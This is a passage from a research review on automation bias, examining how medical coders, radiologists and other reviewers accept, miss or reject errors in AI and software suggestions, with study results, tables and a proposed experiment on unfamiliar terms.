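or the number of concepts both chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. It is 1 when the sets are identical and 0 when they have nothing in common. If one coder records both the kidney disease and the dialysis for "ESKD on NIPD" and another records only the kidney disease, J is 0.5, although neither has recorded anything wrong.

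Lee and colleagues see the drop as a harmless consequence of giving people more options. Coders who type the same phrase into the browser get the same limited set of results. The model's list contains valid concepts that none of them would have found, so two coders can choose differently and both be right. The improvement in accuracy supports this to some extent, because coders should have done worse if they had started to guess at random.

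Alternatively, the list may have given each coder more ways to be wrong. Coders who don't know a term and see twenty plausible candidates might disagree because they use different shortcuts. One might choose the broadest candidate, another the one that shares the most words with the note, and a third the one at the top.

Notes with a single right concept in the reference answer help to separate these explanations. Coders working alone put that concept first in 83.0% of these notes, yet their agreement was 0.969, so any two of them must have given the same "wrong" answer in roughly one note out of seven. With the model, they were right more often (87.0%) but agreed less, so their errors were less alike. This could explain the fall to 0.836 even if no note had more than one valid answer. Some of the "wrong" answers may also have been acceptable ones that the reference panel had not chosen,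 or a coder may have added a second concept after the right one.

For notes with several concepts, differences in thoroughness probably explain a good part of the much larger drop. Mapper C's longer lists would lower the index whether or not the extra concepts were right. To find out how much of the disagreement is harmless, an independent panel, blind to the source of each choice, could judge whether both choices in each differing pair are acceptable.

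The drop makes it unlikely that all three coders routinely accepted the first suggestion, because they would then have agreed more. Mapper C chose the top candidate 34.8% of the time, and the other two chose it about 43% of the time. Coders might still have taken shortcuts further down the list, such as choosing a concept for its wording.

### What Seoul can't tell us about unfamiliar terms

Lee and colleagues broke their results down by clinical category and by the number of concepts in a note, but not by how rare a term was or whether the coders knew it. The results for "advanced treatment" are weak evidence about the effect of familiarity. This category had the smallest time saving (35.8%, against 64.6% for symptoms) and was the only one in which the study's overall measure of correct coding did not improve with the model's help. Treatments may well have more obscure names than symptoms,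 but they may also have longer descriptions or fewer exact equivalents in SNOMED CT, which could also explain the results.

The order of the two sessions matters more for this question than for most. Every coder worked alone first and with the model second, on the same notes. A coder who had to look up NIPD in September might have remembered it in February. If so, some terms that were unfamiliar in the first session would have been familiar in the second, which would explain part of the gains in both accuracy and speed. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that four months may not have been long enough to remove all effects of the first session. If half the coders had started with the model, it would have been much easier to separate the model's effect from what coders remembered.

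The times aren't fully comparable either, because the coders reported their own times when they worked alone, while the software logged their times when they used the model. The recorded time fell by half with the model, a large enough drop that some real saving seems likely, but its exact size is uncertain.

Lee and colleagues also did not evaluate the translation, expansion and search stages separately, so it is unclear how often the coders saw a wrong expansion or noticed one. The coders had no access to the rest of the patient's record, where they would normally look when an abbreviation puzzled them. In ordinary work, they might check unfamiliar terms better than these results suggest, if they took the time to open the record.

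### When reviewers accept everything

Lau and colleagues wanted a list of SNOMED CT codes for the harmful effects of medicines. They began with 827 terms from MedDRA, a dictionary for reporting such effects, and software automatically matched 522 of them to codes. Two research pharmacists independently reviewed these matches and searched for codes for the remaining 305 terms. An emergency physician and a clinical pharmacist later checked the map of terms to codes. All four reviewers accepted all 522 automatic matches, making 2,088 decisions without a rejection, which at first looks like a clear case of uncritical review.

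The same two pharmacists disagreed about 139 terms. They had both accepted every automatic match, so they must have disagreed about 46% of the other 305. The pharmacists may have thought hard only when the software offered no code and they had to find one themselves.

But the automatic matches came from an official map between the two terminologies, not from a model. SNOMED International had developed the map with the international body that harmonises drug regulation. Experts had already worked on these 522 pairs, and all of them may have been right. The map did not cover the other 305 terms, so they were probably harder to match. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of seeing a suggestion with the difficulty of the term.

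The acceptances alone cannot show how well the reviewers checked the matches. If none of the 522 matches was wrong, there were no errors to detect and the detection rate d is undefined. If ten were wrong, the reviewers missed all ten and d was zero. The record would be the same in both cases. Lau and colleagues could have distinguished these cases by adding some matches they knew to be wrong, or by asking another pharmacist to code a sample of the 522 terms without seeing the official answer.

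In some comments, the reviewers objected to "solar erythema" because, they said, they had never heard or used it clinically. The code was right, but the unfamiliar name stood out because they knew what sunburn was. With NIPD, the unfamiliar term is in the note itself, so the coder has nothing familiar to compare the suggestion with.

A less reassuring comment concerns the map's treatment of "hyponatremic seizure" and "hyponatremic encephalopathy" as equivalent. Low sodium in the blood can cause both, but encephalopathy is a disturbance of brain function that need not include a seizure, so the equivalence is at least debatable. The reviewers called "hyponatremic encephalopathy" unfriendly to users and proposed adding "hyponatremic seizure" as a synonym. Whether or not this pair was among the 522, the comment shows that people can examine a match closely enough to criticise its wording and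 still accept a questionable meaning.

### Specialists and software on the same letters

Specialists make coding errors too, although their knowledge of the field should help them as reviewers. Del-Pinto, Demetriou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the consistency, quality and challenges in manual and automated coding*, compared how two rheumatologists and a commercial program coded diagnoses from a rheumatology clinic's letters. The rheumatologists and the program worked separately, so nobody reviewed the program's output. A panel of clinicians then agreed on the right codes for 102 diagnosis entries.

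| Exact match with the panel's codes | Rheumatologists (average) | Program |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 78% | 62% |
| Entries with one diagnosis | 88% | 77% |
| Entries with several diagnoses | 21% | 0% |

The panel included both rheumatologists and could see the codes they had chosen, which probably inflated the human scores. Few entries had several diagnoses, so the bottom row is imprecise. Many of the mismatches were minor, and the panel judged only 2% of the rheumatologists' codes and 12% of the program's unacceptable.

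These figures give a rough idea of how much a specialist reviewer could add. The panel rated the human's and the program's codes differently in about a quarter of the entries, and in a third of those it rated the human's codes good and the program's unacceptable. These are the errors we would most want a reviewer to catch. But a specialist who can produce a good code alone may still accept a bad one when the program proposes it, and Del-Pinto and colleagues could not test that with their design.

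One of the program's errors shows why knowledge of the term matters. An entry about a heart attack mentioned a "severe occlusion RAD stented", followed by the state of other coronary arteries. The program coded the heart attack correctly but also added "reactive airway disease", a lung condition also abbreviated RAD. Anyone who knows that doctors put stents in blocked arteries would reject the second code, but a coder who had seen RAD only in a chest clinic might think the patient had both conditions.

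The letters contained diagnoses from rheumatology and other fields, so Del-Pinto and colleagues could in principle have compared the rheumatologists' accuracy inside and outside their speciality. Instead, they grouped the entries by number of diagnoses. Even the comparison by speciality would have tested familiarity only indirectly, because rheumatologists know many common diagnoses from other fields.

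### An experiment that would answer the question

None of these studies varied how well reviewers knew the terms in the model suggestions they checked. The studies also did not measure whether reviewers read uncommon words more slowly, follow translators checking machine-translated terms, or ask specialists to review a model's output in a field other than their own. The studies of abbreviations make it plausible that reviewers make more errors on unfamiliar terms, but they tested whether people could supply a meaning, which is harder than recognising that a proposed meaning is wrong.

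Three papers on drug-name errors don show what happens when a reviewer has never heard of the drug, because they are about names that resemble each other, and a pharmacist can know both drugs well and still pick up the wrong box. *Indication Alerts Intercept Drug Name Confusion Errors* puts wrong-drug errors at one or more per thousand prescriptions and gives hydroxyzine and hydralazine as an example of names that people mix up. *Preventing dispensing errors by alerting for drug confusions* cites a Dutch study that linked a third of the incidents it examined to similar names. Tsuji, Irisa and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in recognition of similar medication names between pharmacists and nurses*, compared errors in the two professions and also grouped them by whether the names were similar.

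A direct test would have to separate a term's familiarity from its length, ambiguity and difficulty. Researchers could choose 200 real abbreviations that a group of coders did not know and teach each coder the meanings of a different random 100. Every abbreviation would then be familiar to some coders and unfamiliar to others. Each would appear in only one note, to keep familiarity separate from frequency.

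The model's suggestion would be wrong in 40 of the 200 notes, 20 with terms each coder had learned and 20 with terms she had not. Some errors would be plausible expansions, and others would be closely related concepts, such as the wrong form of dialysis. The coders could look up anything, and the software would record their searches and the time they spent on each note. Another group would code the same notes without suggestions, to show whether the model's suggestions had caused errors or only failed to prevent them.

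The results could take several forms, each of which would call for a different remedy. If coders notice that something is wrong but can't find the right code, the repair rate r will fall for unfamiliar terms but the detection rate d will not. If they accept whatever sounds right, d will fall, and they may spend no longer on unfamiliar terms than on familiar ones. If they distrust every strange term, they would raise more false alarms and spend more time on searches, and the overcorrection rate o could rise too.

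With 30 coders, the experiment would produce 600 judgements of wrong suggestions for each kind of term. If coders noticed 80% of the errors in familiar terms and 60% in unfamiliar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference would be about plus or minus 5 points, before allowing for differences between coders and between abbreviations. The experiment might underestimate the effect in real work, because someone who learned an abbreviation last week doesn't know it as well as a nurse who has used it on a dialysis ward for ten years.

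## How does seeing the model's answer change the reviewer's judgement?

Automation bias can lead a coder to accept a wrong code that the model suggested, which psychologists call an error of commission, or to overlook a diagnosis that the model left out, which they call an error of omission. The news site AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* defines these terms by outcome, so that a commission error means calling a normal mammogram malignant and an omission error means calling a malignant one normal. A radiologist who accepts a "benign" label on a cancer therefore makes a commission error by the first definition, because they followed a wrong suggestion, but an omission error by the second, because they missed a cancer.

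Seeing the model's answer can distort the reviewer's judgement in several ways. Anchoring means she starts from the suggested answer and adjusts it too little. Reduced search means she looks less carefully because the software has already processed the case. Deference means she forms her own opinion but gives it up because she thinks the software is more likely to be right.

Reviewers may change their judgement after seeing the model's answer because they take a second look at the image or because they defer to the model. These are hard to tell apart, because the final answer may be the same. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports the reasons trainee radiologists gave for changing a rating on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing an AI's output. They mentioned a finding they had overlooked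 about as often as greater trust in the AI than in themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason they gave. People aren't always good judges of why they changed their minds, but the answers suggest that either a second look or deference can lead to a changed rating.

### Following a wrong suggestion

The usual reference point is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists assigned BI-RADS categories to 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, breaks down the results by the radiologists' experience.

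| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the model's suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. With a wrong suggestion, even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images.

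The drop is probably larger than the harm done by wrong suggestions. The figures of around 80% come from images with right suggestions, which presumably helped the radiologists, and not from radiologists working alone. The drop therefore includes the loss of that help as well as the harm.

The experiment also didn't use a real AI system. Real systems often make mistakes on images that are unclear to people too, and simulated errors may be easier or harder to spot. Sánchez points out that the 30% error rate is far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Frequent errors give people more chances to become suspicious, so radiologists might follow a rare error even more readily. But they might also have followed errors more readily in the experiment than they would in a clinic, because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row and no patient would suffer if they were wrong. The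 experiment shows that radiologists of all experience levels can be misled, but its percentages shouldn't be applied to clinical practice.

A smaller study of commercial software found a clearer difference between novices and experts. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, gave nine radiologists 20 brain scans to check for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels). In half of the scans, the software had falsely flagged at least one aneurysm. Each radiologist read every scan with and without the software, at least four weeks apart. The three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely flagged spot in 19 of 30 readings without the software, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended follow-up MRI scans for these spots 21 times with the software and 9 times without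 it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

Three people and 30 readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect, so this result doesn't show that experts are immune. These experts may also have done better than those in the mammography experiment because their task was different. A flag on a brain scan points to one spot, which someone who knows what a harmless loop in a vessel looks like can inspect. A suggested BI-RADS category applies to the whole mammogram, so there is no single spot to check.

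Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled, for legal reasons, to follow up a finding the model had flagged, even if they doubted that it was an aneurysm. More training in reading scans would not change this deference, because it has little to do with what the readers believe.

### Changing one's mind

Researchers can tell what a suggestion changed if people answer before they see it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, did this with 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who looked for abnormalities in X-rays of arms and hands. After giving a first answer, they saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, then its diagnosis with a confidence percentage. The AI had performed well in laboratory tests but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the study.

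| Average accuracy | Before any AI output | After all AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Students, AI right | 44.3% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 49.4% |
| Radiographers, AI right | 50.5% | 65.2% |
| Radiographers, AI wrong | 68.6% | 64.3% |

Wrong AI output lowered the students' accuracy by about ten percentage points and the radiographers' by about four. Students also reported more often than radiographers that the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind (32.7% of the time, against 19.3%). Before seeing the AI's output, both groups were more accurate on the examinations it got wrong than on those it got right. The AI's errors were therefore not limited to cases that people also found hard, and some of them led people to abandon correct answers.

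Each participant saw only three examinations, and 43% used a mobile phone, so the conditions were very different from a hospital's. The study's evidence that students change their minds more often than radiographers is stronger than its evidence that they end up less accurate, because the difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

The heatmaps did not help people spot the AI's mistakes. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell from 66% to 58% after the heatmap, and rose to 72% only after the AI stated its diagnosis. A simulation with six breast radiologists and 200 mammograms suggests that highlighting can help. According to a summary of *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation*, automation bias occurred in 36.1% of cases where the researchers deliberately made the AI give a wrong answer, but in about 17% when the AI also highlighted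 the areas behind its output. A heatmap could plausibly expose an error by highlighting something irrelevant, or make the error more convincing by highlighting something that looks abnormal.

### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis and fluent reasons for it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Qazi and co-workers, published in 2026, in which 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a model's suggestions. For one group, the researchers planted clinically significant errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unaltered suggestions.

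All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the course didn't make them immune to wrong advice. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites a similar result for chest X-rays, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

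People may follow wrong advice from a colleague as readily as from a model. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment in which Gaube and co-workers gave physicians the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. The main problem may therefore be that people struggle to judge any advice when they are unsure, rather than that they place special trust in computers. This is a reason to expect coders to follow wrong suggestions more often on terms they don't know, such as NIPD, although none of these experiments varied familiarity.

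### Missing what the model leaves out

Reviewers can question a wrong suggestion because they see it on the screen, but they get no such cue when the model overlooks something.

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 mammograms alone, then judged them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system missed. Alone, the median reader found 71% of these cancers. With the system, the median fell to 39%.

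All the readers worked alone first, as the Seoul coders did. Here that order makes the evidence of harm more convincing, because any memory of the mammograms should have helped the readers in the second round.

In this mammography study, false flags led readers to raise fewer false alarms, the opposite of their effect in the aneurysm study. On 14 cancer-free mammograms that the system had wrongly marked, the readers' median specificity (the share of cancer-free cases they correctly passed) rose from 21% without the flags to 39% with them.

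Experienced readers may be good at dismissing bad flags and poor at noticing missing ones. But they would also find fewer cancers and raise fewer false alarms if they needed stronger evidence to call anything suspicious whenever the system was on. A third possibility is that the scores shown beside the flags influenced them. The system marked any region that scored at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with three marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious in it when they worked alone, and only two did with the system. They may have taken a score of 35 as a sign that the region was probably harmless. If so, they were relying on the system when they dismissed its flags as well as when they missed cancers it hadn't marked. This is only one image, and showing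 readers the same marks without scores would test the explanation.

The eye-tracking data seem to give only weak support to Taib's explanation, quoted in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026), that readers missed cancers because they put less effort into searching. On the cancers that the system missed, readers fixated on the image 0.44 times a second with AI, compared with 0.47 without it, or less than one fixation fewer over a 25-second reading. That difference seems too small to explain why readers overlooked so many more cancers, unless the missing fixations were the ones that mattered. Some readers may have looked straight at a cancer and dismissed it because the system hadn't marked it.

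The size of the effect is specific to this set of images. The system was wrong on 28 of the 60, and the readers had little experience working with AI. Still, the result matches what the radiologists told Kim and colleagues. Many assumed that the software's makers had set it to catch almost everything, so they worried little about aneurysms it might have missed.

### Prompts in a search for rare cancers

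Neither of these studies used realistic prevalence. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, combined computer prompts with rare targets in a laboratory. They trained volunteers to recognise cancerous masses pasted into real mammograms. In some experiments, a red box marked a suspicious area. Among the images that contained a cancer, the box surrounded it in 60%, was in the wrong place in 20% and was missing in 20%. The volunteers knew that the boxes could be wrong or missing.

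The table shows the results when 2% of images contained a cancer. In one pair of experiments, people looked for a single cancer they had studied beforehand. In the other, they looked for any of eight masses, four cancerous and four benign. The bottom row is an average weighted by how often each kind of prompt occurred.

| Cancers missed at 2% prevalence | One known cancer | Any of eight masses |
|---|---|---|
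| No software | 10.2% | 20.0% |
| Software, box on the cancer | 5.6% | 3.0% |
| Software, box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 24.4% |
| Software, no box | 25.8% | 16.3% |
| Software, all cancers together | 11.5% | 9.9% |

The software's correct boxes helped in both tasks. But when people knew exactly what they were looking for, the software had no overall benefit. They missed more than twice as many unmarked cancers as people without the software, which cancelled out the gain from correct boxes.

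A simple calculation shows how good the software would have to be. Let s be the share of cancers that it marks correctly, and suppose it leaves the rest unmarked. The percentage of cancers missed is then

5.6s + 25.8(1 − s)

which is below the unaided 10.2% only if s is greater than about 0.77. The calculation assumes that people would treat an unmarked image the same way however good the software was. They might well search even less if it almost never missed a cancer.

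Missing boxes did much more harm when cancers were rare. When half the images contained a cancer, people missed only 1.7% of the cancers without a box. Part of the reason may be that people learn that an image without a box is probably clear, and so they reasonably demand more evidence before deciding it contains a cancer. In the low-prevalence condition, 2% of the 5,000 images contained a cancer. Of the 1,250 images with a box, 80 did (6.4%), compared with only 20 of the 3,750 without one (0.5%).

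But the volunteers seem to have searched less rather than become stricter. If they had become stricter, they should have raised fewer false alarms on unmarked images than people without software, but they raised more (2.0% against 0.2%). They also spent less time on each unmarked, cancer-free image (0.67 seconds against 0.93). However, the comparison is between different groups, and those with the software searched 5,000 rare-target images instead of 1,000, so practice or boredom could also have made them quicker and less careful.

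The results for eight masses look better, because people missed about half as many cancers with the software as without it, but they also raised more false alarms. Without the software, people reported a mass in 13.1% of the images that had none. With it, they reported one in 32.2% of such images when there was no box and 47.0% when there was. They had apparently become more willing to report a mass anywhere, which would reduce misses whether or not the boxes were accurate. Prevalence also no longer reliably affected misses in this experiment, so rarity doesn't always make bad prompts more harmful.

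A misplaced box also affected how people classified the masses they found. They correctly classified 72% of the cancers inside a box, but only 60% of those outside a misplaced one. Similarly, a wrong suggestion could make a coder less likely to fix an error even when she notices that something is wrong.

People who search a mammogram before seeing the model's box tend to miss fewer cancers overall than those who see the box from the start, mainly because a misplaced box does less harm. They miss slightly more of the cancers that the box marks correctly, perhaps because they have already made up their minds. Letting people choose whether to see the box is less promising, because they usually don't ask for it.

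These findings come from people who had learned to spot a few kinds of mass and spent about a second on each image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* compared radiologists' assessments with and without AI in a set of mammograms with unusually many cancers. With AI, their sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell by 7% and their specificity rose by 28%. In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, the original assessments of the same kind of case had much lower sensitivity and much higher specificity than the study's radiologists had without AI. So radiologists were more reluctant to call something a cancer both when they used AI and when cancer was rare. If the two effects add up, a radiologist who uses AI in ordinary screening could miss more cancers than studies with many cancers suggest.

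### Why assistance can still be worth having

The best evidence from real screening is more encouraging. Sánchez reviews MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported mammogram reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. Sensitivity was also higher with AI (80.5% against 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In a trial with 685 patients, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 54.8% of patients when software marked growths during colonoscopy, compared with 40.4% without the software.

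These results don't contradict the experiments on wrong suggestions. Software that marks enough of the targets can reduce misses overall while making people worse at finding the ones it doesn't mark. In the aneurysm study, the inexperienced readers fell for false flags, but they found every aneurysm with the software, compared with 69% without it. A hospital might reasonably accept some extra MRI scans for that. However, the study included no scans chosen because the software had missed an aneurysm, so it couldn't show how much harm such misses do.

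AI can also direct reviewers' attention to the right place. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) describes an eye-tracking study in which an AI system drew radiologists' attention to suspicious areas and improved their detection of breast cancer. Hall (2025) reports that 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and that the area under their ROC curve was 4% higher with AI but their sensitivity and specificity did not differ. The AI may have improved how they ranked the images by suspicion without changing many of their final decisions.

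Language models have so far helped doctors less than the models' own scores would suggest. In a trial by Goh and co-workers, which Sánchez also describes, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians could have scored much higher by following it more often.

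Sánchez suggests that the difference lies in how hard the output is to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked region in a few seconds, but to check a complete diagnosis she has to do much of the reasoning herself. Nobody has tested this directly, but it makes sense for coding too. A coder can check a suggested code for sunburn almost at a glance. If she doesn't know the term "NIPD", checking the suggested code takes about as much work as finding it herself, and that is when she is most tempted to accept the suggestion. A pathology study cited in *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives some support for this. In that study, an AI assistant improved performance overall but led people to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases.

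Distrust also causes errors. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, uses the term "algorithmic aversion" for rejecting good advice from software. In Rainey and colleagues' study, when the AI's yes-or-no diagnosis was right, participants' answers after seeing it were still wrong about 37% of the time. Their reluctance to accept its advice was understandable, since the AI was wrong on nearly half the examinations, and their average trust in it fell during the study. But an experienced coder who has seen a model make silly mistakes on common diagnoses may likewise ignore it when it correctly identifies a rare disease that she doesn't recognise.

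## Are errors harder to find when the model is usually right?

A model's mistakes can be rare even when the cases are ordinary. If a coder checks only common diagnoses and the model is right 98% of the time, she sees about two wrong codes in every hundred notes. Wrong codes are then the rare target, so the low-prevalence effect is a reason to expect her to miss a larger share of them than if the model were wrong half the time.

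How rare an error is depends on what the reviewer counts. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft a doctor's note from a consultation, and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of the notes. They also cite a study by Asgari and co-workers, in which 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from model-written notes and found invented content in about 1.5% of the sentences. The two figures are compatible. If invented sentences were scattered at random, a note of 30 sentences would contain at least one about 36% of the time. But a reviewer reading the notes would still meet only about one invented sentence in every 67.

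As the model improves, a reviewer might catch a smaller share of its errors because she needs stronger evidence before objecting. This can be sensible. Suppose her sensitivity, meaning her ability to tell errors from correct outputs, is d′ = 2, and she only wants to be right as often as possible. With the best criterion for objecting, she would catch about 46% of errors if the model is wrong in 10% of cases, but only about 17% if it is wrong in 2%.

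The reviewer might also look less closely because the system seems reliable, which psychologists call complacency. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping effects, with attention central to both. Or she may be as careful as ever, but the errors are harder to spot because a better model no longer makes the obvious ones. More diligence would help a complacent reviewer more than one who can't recognize the remaining errors.

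### Waiting for a single failure

Much of the research on complacency uses simulated flight, in which people monitor an automated system while doing other work. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared automation whose reliability stayed constant with automation whose reliability varied. After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at detecting failures when reliability was constant. When monitoring was their only task, they detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied. People could evidently recognise a failure, so constant reliability most likely led them to give more of their attention to their other tasks.

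Molloy and Parasuraman's *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996) then tested whether people would notice when an automated system failed only once. In 30-minute sessions, people did a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one alongside other tasks. More people noticed a failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both on the simple task and when they had several tasks. People who had only the complex task noticed it equally well early and late. Competing tasks can't explain why people got worse at the simple task, so boredom may matter too.

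Each person in an experiment like this can provide only one answer, because someone who has just seen the system fail is no longer relying on a perfect record. The experiment therefore needs many people. If 10 out of 20 people noticed the failure, the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 28% to 72%.

In *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had people fly a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. They varied the system's reliability and how demanding the displays were to monitor, and also tested whether people could detect a single failure over three sessions. Realistic levels of reliability "severely impaired" monitoring. People also monitored worse as they gained experience with the system and when the displays were more demanding.

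People trusted the system more when it was more reliable, and they monitored it less well. Bailey's (2004) dissertation, *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, appears to describe the same two studies. In it, people who reported more trust and confidence in automation, and more frequent use of it, monitored worse overall. Trust may have made them careless, but people who are poor at noticing failures would also have less reason to lose trust.

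A later experiment seems to contradict these results. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people each watched three automated displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, and they detected failures about equally well on all three. But eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among the displays, so they may have formed one level of trust for the whole system instead of one for each display. If so, the experiment fits with Bailey and Scerbo's finding, but suggests that people don't watch the least reliable part of a system more closely. Participants also overlooked the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, much as radiologists overlooked cancers that software hadn't marked.

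These experiments apply only partly to document review. A pilot can overlook a display altogether, whereas a coder has to respond to every suggestion. But a coder can still click "accept" without reading the note, and has little reason to read it when the model has been right all morning. The experiments make it plausible that coders check a reliable model less carefully, but the size of the effect in an aircraft simulator doesn't reliably predict its size in document review.

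### Judges who knew the model was usually right

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people judged a language model's answers, knowing it was usually but not always right. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. The task involved reading and reasoning, which are closer to a coder's work than watching dials. Each question had two possible answers, and the topics were contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone knows.

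In the first study, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each one, they gave their own answer, questioned GPT-3.5 about it for as long as they liked, and could then change their answer. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand and chosen each person's four so that it was right on exactly three. Before the conversation, half the people also read arguments the model had written for both answers.

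The second study allowed more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes without generative AI. Half of them also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Another ten people researched the questions without any AI.

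| Share of answers correct | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Always accepting the model's answer | 75% | 75% |
| People alone | 55% | 73% (ten people, with web search) |
| People with the model | 69% | 74% |
| People with the model and extra help | 73% | 73% |

None of these groups did better than they would have by accepting every answer. In the first study, the model got 192 questions wrong, and people answered 72 of them (37.5%) correctly. But in 20 of those 72 conversations the model had switched to the right answer by itself, and in four more the person seems to have entered the opposite of what they meant. People caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the right answer from its responses in only 40 conversations, about one in five of the questions it had got wrong.

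The overall accuracy of 71% implies that they also erred on about 18% of the questions the model got right. They therefore avoided 72 of the model's errors and made roughly 100 of their own. Rejecting one of two answers means choosing the other, so the repair rate r was 1, unlike in coding.

People who read arguments for both sides moved less towards the model's answer and were more often right when it was wrong. This finding came from an exploratory analysis, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly, so it needs to be replicated. But if a model is usually right, a method that helps only when it is wrong will barely change average accuracy, and reporting only the average could hide the benefit.

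The list of research points in the second study didn't help. Experts thought only about 40% of the points were likely to lead a non-expert to something useful. In the first wave of freelancers, those with the list did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, where people earned $15 for most of the questions they answered correctly and could stop researching once they reached a conclusion.

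Researching the answers also made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones, even when they were paid for accuracy. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. This mistake is easy to make because a wrong answer can be based on many true statements. A coder would make the same mistake by looking up "ESKD", finding that the model expanded it correctly, and then trusting its expansion of "NIPD".

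But the questions may also have been misleading. If GPT-4 went wrong where ordinary websites are confusing, people who did their research could still reach the same wrong answer. The ten people without AI scored 73% overall, but that score combines the questions GPT-4 got right with the ones it got wrong, so it doesn't show whether this happened. Two of the ten did better than all 106 people who saw the model's answers, and two did worse than almost all of them. Seeing the same answers seems to have made people's scores more similar.

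Both studies fixed the model's accuracy at 75%, so they can't show whether people would catch a smaller share of errors at 95%. They do show that people who lack specialist knowledge and know that the model is usually right find its errors hard to catch. GPT-3.5 also sometimes contradicted itself, which was a clue that it had made an error. A more consistent model would offer fewer such clues.

In an experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that people may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers for the rest. A coder who followed that rule would correct the model on familiar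 terms and accept whatever it proposed for unfamiliar ones. The rule would also become less useful as models improve, because the coder would know fewer things that the model didn't.

### Errors in fluent text

Specialists miss many errors in text too. In a 2026 study by May and co-workers, researchers planted errors such as the wrong chemotherapy regimen in simulated discharge summaries. Targeted Oncology's *AI Models May Serve as Scalable Adjunct to Oncology Documentation Workflows* (2026) reports how many each reader found:

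| Reader | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8% |
| GPT o4-mini-high | 87.8% |
| Oncology specialists (average) | 47.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model that a hospital can run locally | 35.6% |

These readers were specialists, so unfamiliar vocabulary probably doesn't explain most of the errors they missed. A wrong regimen in a well-written summary can read as smoothly as the right one. A detection rate means little without a count of false alarms, because a model that objected to every sentence would find 100% of the errors. The journal article also raises false positives as a concern.

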